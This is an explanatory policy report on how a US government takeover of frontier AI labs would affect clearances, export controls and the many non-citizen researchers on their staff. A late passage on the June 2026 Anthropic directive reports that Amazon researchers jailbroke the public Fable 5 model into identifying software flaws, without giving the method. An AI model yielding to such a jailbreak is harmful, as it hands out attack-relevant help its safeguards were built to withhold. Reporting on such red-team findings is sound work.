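# Security clearances and foreign-national researchers in a nationalized frontier AI project

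## What would a government takeover change about who may work on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI models. In the United States, a few private companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, several writers and one congressional commission have predicted or urged a takeover, in which the government would gain control of this work through ownership, contracts or compulsion. A takeover would probably bring secrecy, because the usual argument for one is that China is stealing American AI research. Secrecy would limit who could do the work, because seeing classified information requires a security clearance, a government finding that a person may receive such information up to a set level. Clearances usually take months, and non-citizens, including permanent residents with green cards, normally cannot hold one.

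Suppose a lab's managers tell their researchers that the work is now classified. One researcher is American, one is from India and holds a green card, and one is a Canadian on a work visa. None of them has a clearance, so none may open the code they wrote the previous week, though they all still remember it. The American can apply for a clearance and wait. The other two could wait for years and still not qualify, unless the government grants them a limited access authorization, a narrow permission that lets a non-citizen with rare skills see specified classified information. Most of these problems occur during the absorption period, the months in which a lab's staff, models and records move into the classified project.

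### How classification works

The government classifies information whose release could harm national security. It uses three levels: Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. To see a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a job-related reason to see that particular document, which officials call need-to-know. The most closely held programmes and kinds of intelligence also require a further permission called compartmented access, and people usually read that material in a specially built secure room called a SCIF.

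Many AI researchers might find need-to-know rules a bigger shock than the clearance itself. In his influential 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal restrictions on access. Some labs have tightened security since. Still, an engineer used to asking any colleague how anything works would have to give that up, even with a Top Secret clearance.

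There is also a legal obstacle in the Monday story, because the ordinary classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or otherwise controls. Nuclear weapons data is the well-known exception. The rules generally don't cover research that a private lab does with its investors' money, so the government would have to take over in some way before it could classify that research. What happens to the staff depends a good deal on how it takes over.

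### Three forms of takeover

In the simplest kind of takeover, the government buys or seizes a lab outright, and the researchers become public employees or work for a state-owned company. Ownership alone does not require anyone to hold a clearance. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electric utility, but does not treat its power plants as state secrets, and a publicly owned AI lab could in principle publish all its work. Staff would face vetting only if the government also chose to keep the work secret. A partial stake would impose even less on them, since a shareholder has no particular reason to investigate the engineers.

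The government could instead run one central project and leave much of the work to contractors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a version of this, under direct government control, that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Researchers might stay on a company's payroll, as Lockheed Martin engineers do when they build fighter jets for the Pentagon. This arrangement would rely most heavily on clearances. Anyone doing the core work would need one, very likely with compartmented access as well, and would do that work at a secure site.

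The labs could also stay private while the government gradually increases its control, which some analysts call soft nationalization. For staff, this could mean clearances for key researchers, limits on foreign travel, and bans on joining a rival country's companies after leaving. The most extreme step would be compulsory employment by the state. Those who expect soft nationalization point out that the labs are closely tied to some of the largest companies in the world, and that Washington could get most of what it wants from control without the expense and lawsuits of ownership. That seems right for a moderately worried government, but one that had just watched a rival steal a decisive weapon might not care much about the lawsuits.

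How soft the approach would feel inside a lab depends on how many people officials designate as "key". If they designate fifty, everyone else carries on more or less as before, but if they designate everyone with access to the main codebase, the result is hard to tell apart from a central project.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to orders for national defense, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it during a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. But the act's power to force contracts on companies exempts employment contracts, so the government could use that power to make a lab do the work but not to make any particular researcher stay and do it.

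### Guarding a file and guarding a conversation

Any secret AI project would have to protect both its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, and researchers carry many of them in their heads.

Protecting model weights is mostly an engineering problem. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists defenses including data centers cut off from outside networks, military-grade physical security, hardware encryption, and a requirement that several people approve any code before it runs. These defenses are expensive and may take years to build, but they can allow a fair number of researchers to stay, because a person can run experiments on a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy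 it.

Ideas cannot be protected by an interface of this kind. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that current and former lab researchers said a single algorithmic insight could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that costs $10 billion to build with public methods but might cost $1 billion for someone who had stolen the insight. The researchers' figures come from interviews and should be treated as rough. But there is little doubt that valuable methods can leak through conversation, so protecting them means choosing who works on them, limiting what each person learns and monitoring those people afterwards.

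Clearances are not the only way to protect secrets. Aschenbrenner's own best counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's edge. He also thinks that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. If he is right, the group that needs the most intense vetting is far smaller than the whole staff. But narrowing access from thousands of people to dozens protects only future discoveries, because the thousands already know the existing ones.

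Aschenbrenner wants research methods secured years before model weights, because the labs are already working out how to build the systems that will matter later. Once a model can do AI research by itself, its weights become the more valuable target, because a thief who copies them can use the model to do research.

### What the proposals ask of the staff

The best-known official call for a takeover came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Its concrete steps covered long-term contracting authority, funding and priority access to supplies, but did not specify who could work on the program.

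In *IV. The Project*, another essay in his series, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He doubts that it will look like "literal nationalization" and expects something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture that the labs "voluntarily" join. In his scenario, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location and accepts extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF and less freedom to leave.

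He also wants the project to combine Western efforts and bring together the best scientists. That fits badly with a clearance system built around US citizenship. A British or Canadian researcher would be the sort of ally he has in mind, but would still be ineligible under the ordinary rules.

Harris and Harris address this problem directly and offer by far the most detailed plan for staff. They say that many of the best researchers come from abroad, so a project must find a way to "vet, clear, and hire" foreigners, and they suggest a large expansion of limited access authorizations. They consider the normal Top Secret process too slow and too shallow, since it ignores much of the publicly available information about a person. Under their plan, private firms would run background checks, including on where researchers' relatives live and where the researchers have traveled. An executive order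 would tie access to the results and let labs hire and dismiss people based on them. Researchers would then be monitored continuously, to the point of handing over their personal phones and laptops for review.

Harris and Harris argue that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people, including some US citizens, through their family and property in China. Clearance law draws its line at citizenship, but on this view citizenship is a poor guide to risk. A naturalized citizen with parents in Shanghai may be more exposed than a Norwegian on a visa. This claim relies heavily on unnamed former officials, as does their statement that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. They concede that the project would lose some of its most capable people under strict screening.

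They also have doubts about the government as an employer. They consider the Department of Energy the most likely home for a project, but most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, did not think officials would run one well day to day. So they settle on a public-private partnership in which the government supervises security and the chain of command while the labs do the research.

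The calls for public ownership that appeared in 2026 start from different premises. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for nationalization on the condition stated in the title of their August essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman sets no such condition. In his October 30 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and he replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. He objects to who owns the labs, but he is also alarmed that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, so he is unlikely to support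 a project run inside a classified facility. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want to keep every researcher, citizen or not.

### The case against

Adam Thierer rejects all forms of nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He calls full government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" (a different sense from the one above, since a stake need not involve control). He argues that both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. In a market, firms find out which ideas work by trying them, whereas under nationalization officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

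Thierer's argument about innovation also has a consequence for staff. A researcher rejected by one lab can currently apply to another. If a single project did all the frontier work, one unfavorable vetting decision would shut that person out of the field, at least in the United States. This objection is strongest against the central project and barely applies to a minority shareholding.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons criticizes the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons that underlies many of these plans. She notes that it has spread through official rhetoric, with Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She grants that the analogy is useful in one respect, as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether presidents or chief executives. But she argues that it misdirects policy, and that the government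 needs space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. The analogy also fits personnel policy poorly, because the Manhattan Project could set its security rules as it hired, while an AI project would have to impose them on people who already know the secrets.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* favors planning for a central project, but warns that one without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. A large part of that worry is that a takeover might itself cause leaks.

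### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier lab, and the public record showed no order classifying the labs' work as a whole. The closest thing to an active proposal was public part-ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had held early talks with labs about federal shares, according to Thierer's essay. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Trump hinted he liked public stakes, while his former AI adviser David Sacks warned against them. OpenAI head Sam Altman had said earlier in the year that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

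The announcements in autumn 2026 were less of a takeover than they sounded. On September 29 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". At the White House the same day, AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and reviews of their models. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

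Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee of officials that reports to him and his chief of staff. He described its job as coordinating the federal government's effort to keep America in the lead, as quoted in ABC News's *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that it will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The announcement did not transfer any company, model or employee to the government.

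The task force's membership suggests more than its mandate does about who would decide which researchers could stay. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, is a member. Clayton's office sets clearance policy for the whole government, and Kupor's sets the standards for judging fitness for federal employment. If the government classified a lab's work, the two officials with the most say over who could continue it would already be on the task force.

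## How many researchers at US AI labs are not US citizens?

No frontier lab publishes how many of its researchers are not US citizens. A reasonable estimate from public data is 20 to 60 percent of a lab's technical staff, with a middle guess near 40 percent. The range is wide because almost every available figure measures birthplace or education, while clearance rules depend on citizenship.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed both nationalization and immigration policy among the risks to its business, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. The filing gives no count of the staff who might be affected, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

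### Foreign-born, foreign-educated and non-citizen

Foreign-born, foreign-educated and non-citizen researchers are different groups, though people often conflate them. A woman born in Shanghai who became a US citizen in 2015 is foreign-born, but she can apply for a clearance like any other American. A man from Ohio with a master's degree from Oxford is foreign-educated and has been a citizen all his life. A Chinese national who earned his first degree at Berkeley counts as American in any dataset that sorts people by the country of their first degree, but he is the only one of the three who normally could not get a clearance.

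Researchers who study the AI workforce rarely have access to immigration records, so they work from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. These usually list where someone studied but almost never their citizenship.

### The main counts

The best-known figure is 70 percent, from *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a paper by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 US-based AI researchers with the most papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. Because the lists overlapped, they included 217 people in total. CSET then searched public profiles and found that at least 152 of the 217, or 70 percent, were born, went to high school or pursued a degree abroad. China was the most common origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with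 10 and Taiwan with 9.

CSET makes no claim about anyone's legal status, and the 217 people it studied don't much resemble the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent held university posts when they published the work. Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, long enough ago for many of them to have become citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) gives the figure "as of July 2023", but the papers date from 2010 to 2021 and the career information from September 2022.

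A second line of research studies people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treats the country of a person's first degree as their origin. The think tank MacroPolo began this work, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) is its study of the 2022 conference. Of the authors working at US institutions, 75 percent had first degrees from either the United States or China, up from 58 percent in 2019. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* gives the split as 38 percent China and 37 percent United States, so about 63 percent had first degrees from outside the United States. China's one-point lead is too small to mean much, because MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a 7 percent margin of error for the full sample of 867 authors, and the margin for the US-based group is larger.

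The newest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They applied MacroPolo's method to more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Worldwide, 57 percent of these authors had first degrees from China and 13 percent from the United States, while 34 percent of all authors worked in the United States. Since 89 percent of the US-educated authors worked there too, a short calculation gives their share of the US-based group:

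0.13 × 0.89 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.34

About two-thirds of the elite researchers working in the United States took their first degree in another country. The China-educated share rose by 4 percentage points from 2022, which would put it at around 42 percent if the starting point is MacroPolo's 38 percent.

The numbers are somewhat lower for broader populations. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, says most PhD-level AI researchers in the country were born abroad. An early CSET study found that 59 percent of employed US computer scientists with PhDs were born abroad, as Minghe Hu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The only evidence about the labs themselves is hearsay. An unnamed senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that the foreign-born share was "well over 50%" and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's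 impression, but it is reasonably consistent with the other figures.

### Two MacroPolo figures that MacroPolo did not produce

Just Security also credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences studied in China and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. Both figures come from "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which appeared on an archive site after MacroPolo had closed. MacroPolo's closing notice, on its *Regional Dives* page, says it will publish no new work there. The archive site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the China-trained share as 47 percent, but the tracker on the same site gives 38 percent.

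The bigger problem is that Version 3.0 contradicts the real data. It puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China at 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used the original 2019 sample, which Sheehan had helped to compile, and give 37 percent for that year. The Carnegie count for 2025 gives 69 percent. The 72 percent figure should be dropped. The 38 percent figure is misleading because it matches a real MacroPolo number for a different measure, the China-educated share of top researchers working in the United States in 2022.

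### How many of them have become citizens?

Between half and three-quarters of a lab's researchers are probably foreign-born. The non-citizen share must be lower, because some foreign-born researchers have naturalized.

Many foreign-born researchers have had time to become US citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, and CSET reports that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top US AI doctoral programs planned to seek permanent residency or citizenship once eligible. The number who obtained either is unknown.

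The wait for a green card depends heavily on nationality. In one common category, for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, CSET found that Chinese applicants waited about four years, while Indian applicants whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least eleven. With the five years before citizenship added, an Indian researcher in that queue could spend sixteen years in the country and still be ineligible for a clearance. Some top researchers can use a faster category. But the queue may be getting harder to join. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the Trump administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a program that many workers need for an employment-based green card.

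The best direct evidence on citizenship concerns students. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens made up nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates from US universities. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees. Labs recruit heavily from new PhDs, so nearly half is a fair starting estimate for the non-citizen share of their younger researchers. It could be too high, since some graduates leave the country and others naturalize, or too low, since labs also hire people who trained entirely abroad.

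Rahman, citing US immigration data, reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The count leaves out green-card holders, people on other work visas and recent graduates still working on student visas. It includes people who have since left the company or become permanent residents, and some of the 219 may not be researchers. The figure therefore can't be used to calculate what percentage of Anthropic's researchers are not US citizens.

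### Where the counts may be too low

The conference data don't count researchers as foreign if they came to the United States for their first degree. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technical team for OpenAI's video model Sora, who was born and raised in China and took his first degree at Berkeley. MacroPolo and Carnegie would both classify him under the United States. CSET's method also tends to undercount foreign researchers, because it left anyone with an unclear background out of the foreign group.

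The share could also be higher than average on the most important teams. In July 2025 an unofficial list of 44 people in Meta's new superintelligence group circulated online. NDTV reported that half of them were from China, and Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* adds that 75 percent were first-generation immigrants. Bizz Buzz, a minor outlet, had reported that the first eleven hires named were all immigrants.

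None of this establishes anyone's citizenship. Neowin uses "Chinese talent" in its headline but "Chinese nationals" in its text, although a first-generation immigrant from China may well be a US citizen. Senior researchers have typically been in the country longer than new PhDs, so it is quite possible that the non-citizen share falls with seniority while the foreign-born share rises. The Meta list is decent evidence that immigrants are common on elite teams, but weak evidence of how many of them a clearance rule would exclude.

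### A lab with 1,000 technical staff

Immigration status is one of the main factors in a non-citizen's access to the work. Unlike the clearance rules, export-control law treats permanent residents much like citizens, but it treats most visa holders as foreign persons. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, and the company cut off access for its own foreign-person employees for more than two weeks, according to Just Security.

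Nationality also affects a researcher's chance of an exception. Officials may make exceptions for researchers from close allies such as Britain and Canada. Nationals of China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries of concern face the most suspicion and get the fewest exceptions. Most other nationals, including Indians, fall in between.

The table applies these distinctions to an imaginary lab. Every percentage behind it is an assumption, chosen as follows:

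- The foreign-origin share is 50 percent in the low case, two-thirds in the middle case (close to the Carnegie result) and 75 percent in the high case (close to the Meta list).
- The share of those people who are not yet citizens is 40, 60 and 80 percent. No public source measures this, and it is the weakest number here.
- In all three cases, half of the non-citizens come from countries of concern, 20 percent from close allies and 30 percent from elsewhere.
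- In all three cases, 40 percent of each nationality group have green cards and the rest are on visas.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Green card, close ally | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Green card, country of concern | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Green card, other country | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Visa, close ally | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Visa, country of concern | 60 | 120 | 180 |
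| Visa, other country | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| All non-citizens | 200 | 400 | 600 |

In the middle case, a strict clearance requirement would exclude 400 people. Mistaking CSET's 70 percent for the share of non-citizens would raise that estimate to 700. A rule based on export-control categories would apply only to the 240 on visas. The middle case also includes about 267 citizens of foreign origin, who could apply for a clearance but might face longer questioning about relatives abroad.

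The China share could easily be wrong. A third of CSET's foreign-born or foreign-educated group came from China, while in MacroPolo's 2022 data China accounted for about 60 percent of US-based researchers with foreign first degrees. If only China's share is changed to match these figures, the middle case would contain about 130 to 240 Chinese nationals. Splitting green cards evenly across nationalities is also unrealistic. Because of the green card queues, Indian researchers are probably more likely to be on visas than an even split would imply, and British researchers less likely.

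### Which teams they sit in

The loss of non-citizen staff could be tolerable or crippling, depending on what the government classifies and who works on it. Suppose it classifies only the newest training methods, and 50 of the 1,000 staff work on them. If the lab's 400 non-citizens are spread evenly, the project loses 20 of the 50 and everyone else keeps working. If the core team resembles the Meta list and few of its immigrants have naturalized (the high case), the project loses 30. If the team has the same share of immigrants but most have been in the country long enough to naturalize, so that only 40 percent of them are non-citizens (the low case), it loses 15. Classifying the whole codebase would exclude all 400.

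Headcounts also don't measure how hard each researcher would be to replace. If only three people at a 1,000-person lab understand how to keep a very large training run from failing halfway through, and two of them are Chinese nationals on visas, excluding those two would remove 0.2 percent of the staff but might stop the lab's main project for weeks. Losing forty engineers from the lab's consumer apps would probably do less damage to the research, and those engineers might never need access to the secrets.

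## What does US law let a non-citizen see?

A non-citizen at a frontier lab can now see almost anything the lab chooses to show them, because the government has not classified the work and has rarely applied export controls to AI models. A government takeover could change this through either of two bodies of law, and a researcher allowed access under one could still be barred under the other. Classification law lets very few non-citizens see secrets. Export-control law restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners and may require a lab to get a license before showing it to staff on visas.

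### The citizenship rule and its exception

*Executive Order 12968* (1995) sets the basic rule. Officials may grant eligibility for classified information only to US citizens, and only after an investigation affirmatively shows that the applicant is loyal, trustworthy and free of conflicting allegiances. They must refuse if any doubt remains.

The order also contains an exception, which officials now apply through the limited access authorization. An agency may show a non-citizen some classified information on these conditions:

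- The agency has a compelling reason connected to its mission.
- The person has special expertise.
- The access covers only a specific program, project or contract.
- The information is no more sensitive than what the United States would release to the person's country of citizenship.
- Investigators can properly check the last ten years of the person's life.

The head of an agency, or the senior official who runs its personnel security, can make exceptions even to these conditions to serve "substantial national security interests". The citizenship rule comes from an executive order, so a president who wanted foreign researchers in the project could change it without asking Congress.

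The ten-year condition favors people who have lived in the United States for a long time. A Chinese national who arrived for college in 2014 could meet it, because American investigators can check everything that person has done since then. A Chinese national who arrived in 2023 probably couldn't, because the investigators would have to make inquiries in China. Both fail the condition about release regardless of what the investigators find, because it depends on what the US government would share with the Chinese government.

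This condition is awkward even for allies. Before a British engineer can read about a secret training method, an American official has to decide that the method may be released to Britain. Officials might approve a few methods, but they would probably hesitate to release a lab's whole codebase, because the project's purpose is to keep a national lead.

### Stricter rules for contractors

If the labs stayed private and worked under government contract, a second set of rules would apply, the industrial security rules for companies that handle classified information (32 CFR Part 117, eCFR text of July 2026). These rules require contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. Officials may grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization only in rare circumstances, when a contract urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no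 citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available.

Under these rules, a limited access authorization can never cover:

- Top Secret information
- intelligence information
- nuclear weapons data
- communications security information, such as the workings of government encryption
- secrets that another government has supplied
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country

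A separate arrangement lets a British or Canadian researcher see NATO secrets while working on a NATO contract, but an American AI project would not normally qualify.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles applications, and its *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the procedure. The employer first obtains a written decision that the information may be disclosed, or an export license approved by the State Department. The official responsible for the contract then endorses the request, and the employer submits a technology control plan, its written rules on who may reach controlled technology. If DCSA approves, the researcher fills in the standard clearance questionnaire and goes through the kind of investigation an American needs for Top Secret, even though the authorization only allows access up to Secret. The authorization ends when the project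 ends. The government treats any access the researcher gains to classified information outside the authorization's scope as a compromise of that information.

The Secret ceiling is a serious problem for Harris and Harris's plan to expand these authorizations. People who favor a takeover tend to believe that losing the model weights or the best training methods would do exceptionally grave damage, which is the test for Top Secret. The government would have to classify the core work lower than its own argument implies, or change the rule. Changing it may not be very hard, since the ceiling appears in the contractor rules but not in the exception that Clinton wrote. Officials could raise it by revising a regulation.

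Non-citizens also can't get an interim clearance, which officials may grant to Americans while their investigations continue. An American engineer might return to work after early checks while a Canadian colleague who wrote half the code waits for a decision on a limited access authorization. A contractor's senior management official must be eligible for classified information, so a lab with a non-citizen in that post would have to appoint someone else.

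The middle case of the imaginary lab in the previous section gives a rough idea of how many people the exception could cover. Of the lab's 400 non-citizens, 200 come from countries of concern, and officials would almost never approve releasing the project's secrets to those governments. Another 80 come from close allies. Officials are unlikely to approve all 80, since the exception is for "rare circumstances", but if they did, a fifth of the excluded staff could return, and only to work at the Secret level. Access for the remaining 120, including the Indians, would depend on case-by-case decisions about what their countries may see.

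If the government bought a lab outright and its researchers became federal employees, the contractor rules would no longer govern them. Their access would depend on Clinton's order and the employing agency's own rules. An agency head who wanted a particular foreign scientist would then have more room to use the waiver.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Nuclear weapons data falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and on using that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, with her own money, creates Restricted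 Data by writing it down.

Congress could copy this approach in a law nationalizing frontier AI. The law could then cover a private lab's own research, which ordinary classification doesn't. It might, for example, define restricted AI data as any unpublished method for training models above a certain size. Those methods would become secret on the day the law took effect, no matter who owned the lab.

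Such a law could be harsher on non-citizens than ordinary classification. If a Chinese researcher thought of a better training method after it passed, his own idea would be a secret he had no permission to possess. A British colleague would be little better off, because the contractor rules exclude Restricted Data from limited access authorizations even for citizens of allied countries. Congress could write a less strict version, though. The nuclear law allows sharing with other countries under formal agreements, and Britain has received American weapons data under one since 1958.

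Courts have also never fully tested the idea that private thoughts can be born secret. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment permits this kind of secrecy. A similar rule for AI would probably be harder to defend, since far more people know how to train a large model today than knew how to design a hydrogen bomb in 1979.

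### How export control treats foreign staff

Export control requires permission before certain technology goes to another country or to a foreign person, but it doesn't make the technology secret. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls civilian technology that also has military uses. The State Department controls, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, weapons and the technical data behind them.

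If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague there, US law treats that as an export to France, even though the design never leaves the country. This is called a deemed export, and chip makers, aerospace companies and universities have dealt with the rule for decades.

The Commerce and State Departments can assign the same person different nationalities. Commerce uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State counts every citizenship the person has ever held. A researcher who held Chinese citizenship before becoming a Canadian citizen is Canadian under Commerce's rules but both Canadian and Chinese under State's arms export rules.

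A lab may need a license to show controlled technology to a foreign person, and each application covers one employee. According to Just Security, officials study the employee's résumé for signs that the technology might be diverted, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide. Labs can sometimes use an exception to skip the license for nationals of partner countries. There is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. A lab can still apply for a license for them under the Commerce rules, but under the arms rules the State Department has a policy of denying such licenses.

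These rules have so far had little to do with most AI research. But Just Security argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology. An employee who checks whether an unreleased model will help someone build a biological weapon might receive details that the law restricts, and the lab can't always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the Commerce rules or the arms rules. A cautious lab would therefore keep its Chinese nationals off tests designed to draw out weapons information, though this affects a small number of jobs.

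### Four researchers under both systems

Export-control law and classification law differ most on permanent residents. Export-control law treats them as US persons, while classification law treats them like other non-citizens. The table shows how this applies to four researchers at the same lab.

| Researcher | Technology under Commerce controls | Secret information | Top Secret information | Restricted Data |
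|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, work visa | License or exception | Only with a limited access authorization | No | No |
| Indian, green card | Yes | Only with a limited access authorization | No | No |
| Chinese, work visa | License | Almost never | No | No |
| Naturalized American | Yes | With a clearance | With a clearance | With a clearance |

If the government put the lab's code under export control, the Indian researcher could keep working on it like any American. If it classified the code instead, she would lose access despite her green card. Her chance of getting a limited access authorization would depend on what the United States is willing to release to India. The British researcher has a much weaker right to live in the country but might well get an authorization before she does, because the United States shares more classified information with Britain than with India.

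The Chinese researcher has a small chance of access under export control law, because officials reviewing a license application can consider him as an individual. He has almost no chance under classification law, which would require officials to turn him down even if they found him completely trustworthy, unless an agency head waived the condition about release to China.

A naturalized American can apply for a clearance on the same formal terms as a citizen born in the US. The contractor rules accept a naturalization certificate as proof of citizenship, and Clinton's executive order on access to classified information forbids discrimination by national origin. Investigators may still take longer to review her relatives abroad. She may be fully cleared even if her brother, who has the same parents but is a Chinese citizen on a visa, can't get any clearance.

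### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government showed that it could cut foreign researchers off from a frontier model without taking over a lab or classifying anything. Officials had already floated a ban on frontier-model access for foreign employees at US labs, according to reporting by the technology news site The Information that Just Security summarizes. Industry objections kept the ban out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2. Days later, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their models, possibly by helping them vet staff. Such vetting could help labs keep the foreign staff whom other officials were looking for ways to exclude.

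On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a small group of organizations that defend computer systems got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that got it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license before any export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration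 freezes its top AI models*, 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times). The Financial Times also reported that the industry had been working in the preceding days to ensure that foreign researchers could keep developing advanced models.

The letter gave no details of the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order covered every foreign national, including British and Canadian employees in San Francisco. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends private letters telling companies they need a license, usually to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers, but that this one was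 unprecedented in its breadth.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign-national employees and that the company had to disable both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Neither statement says whether Anthropic's American employees kept their access.

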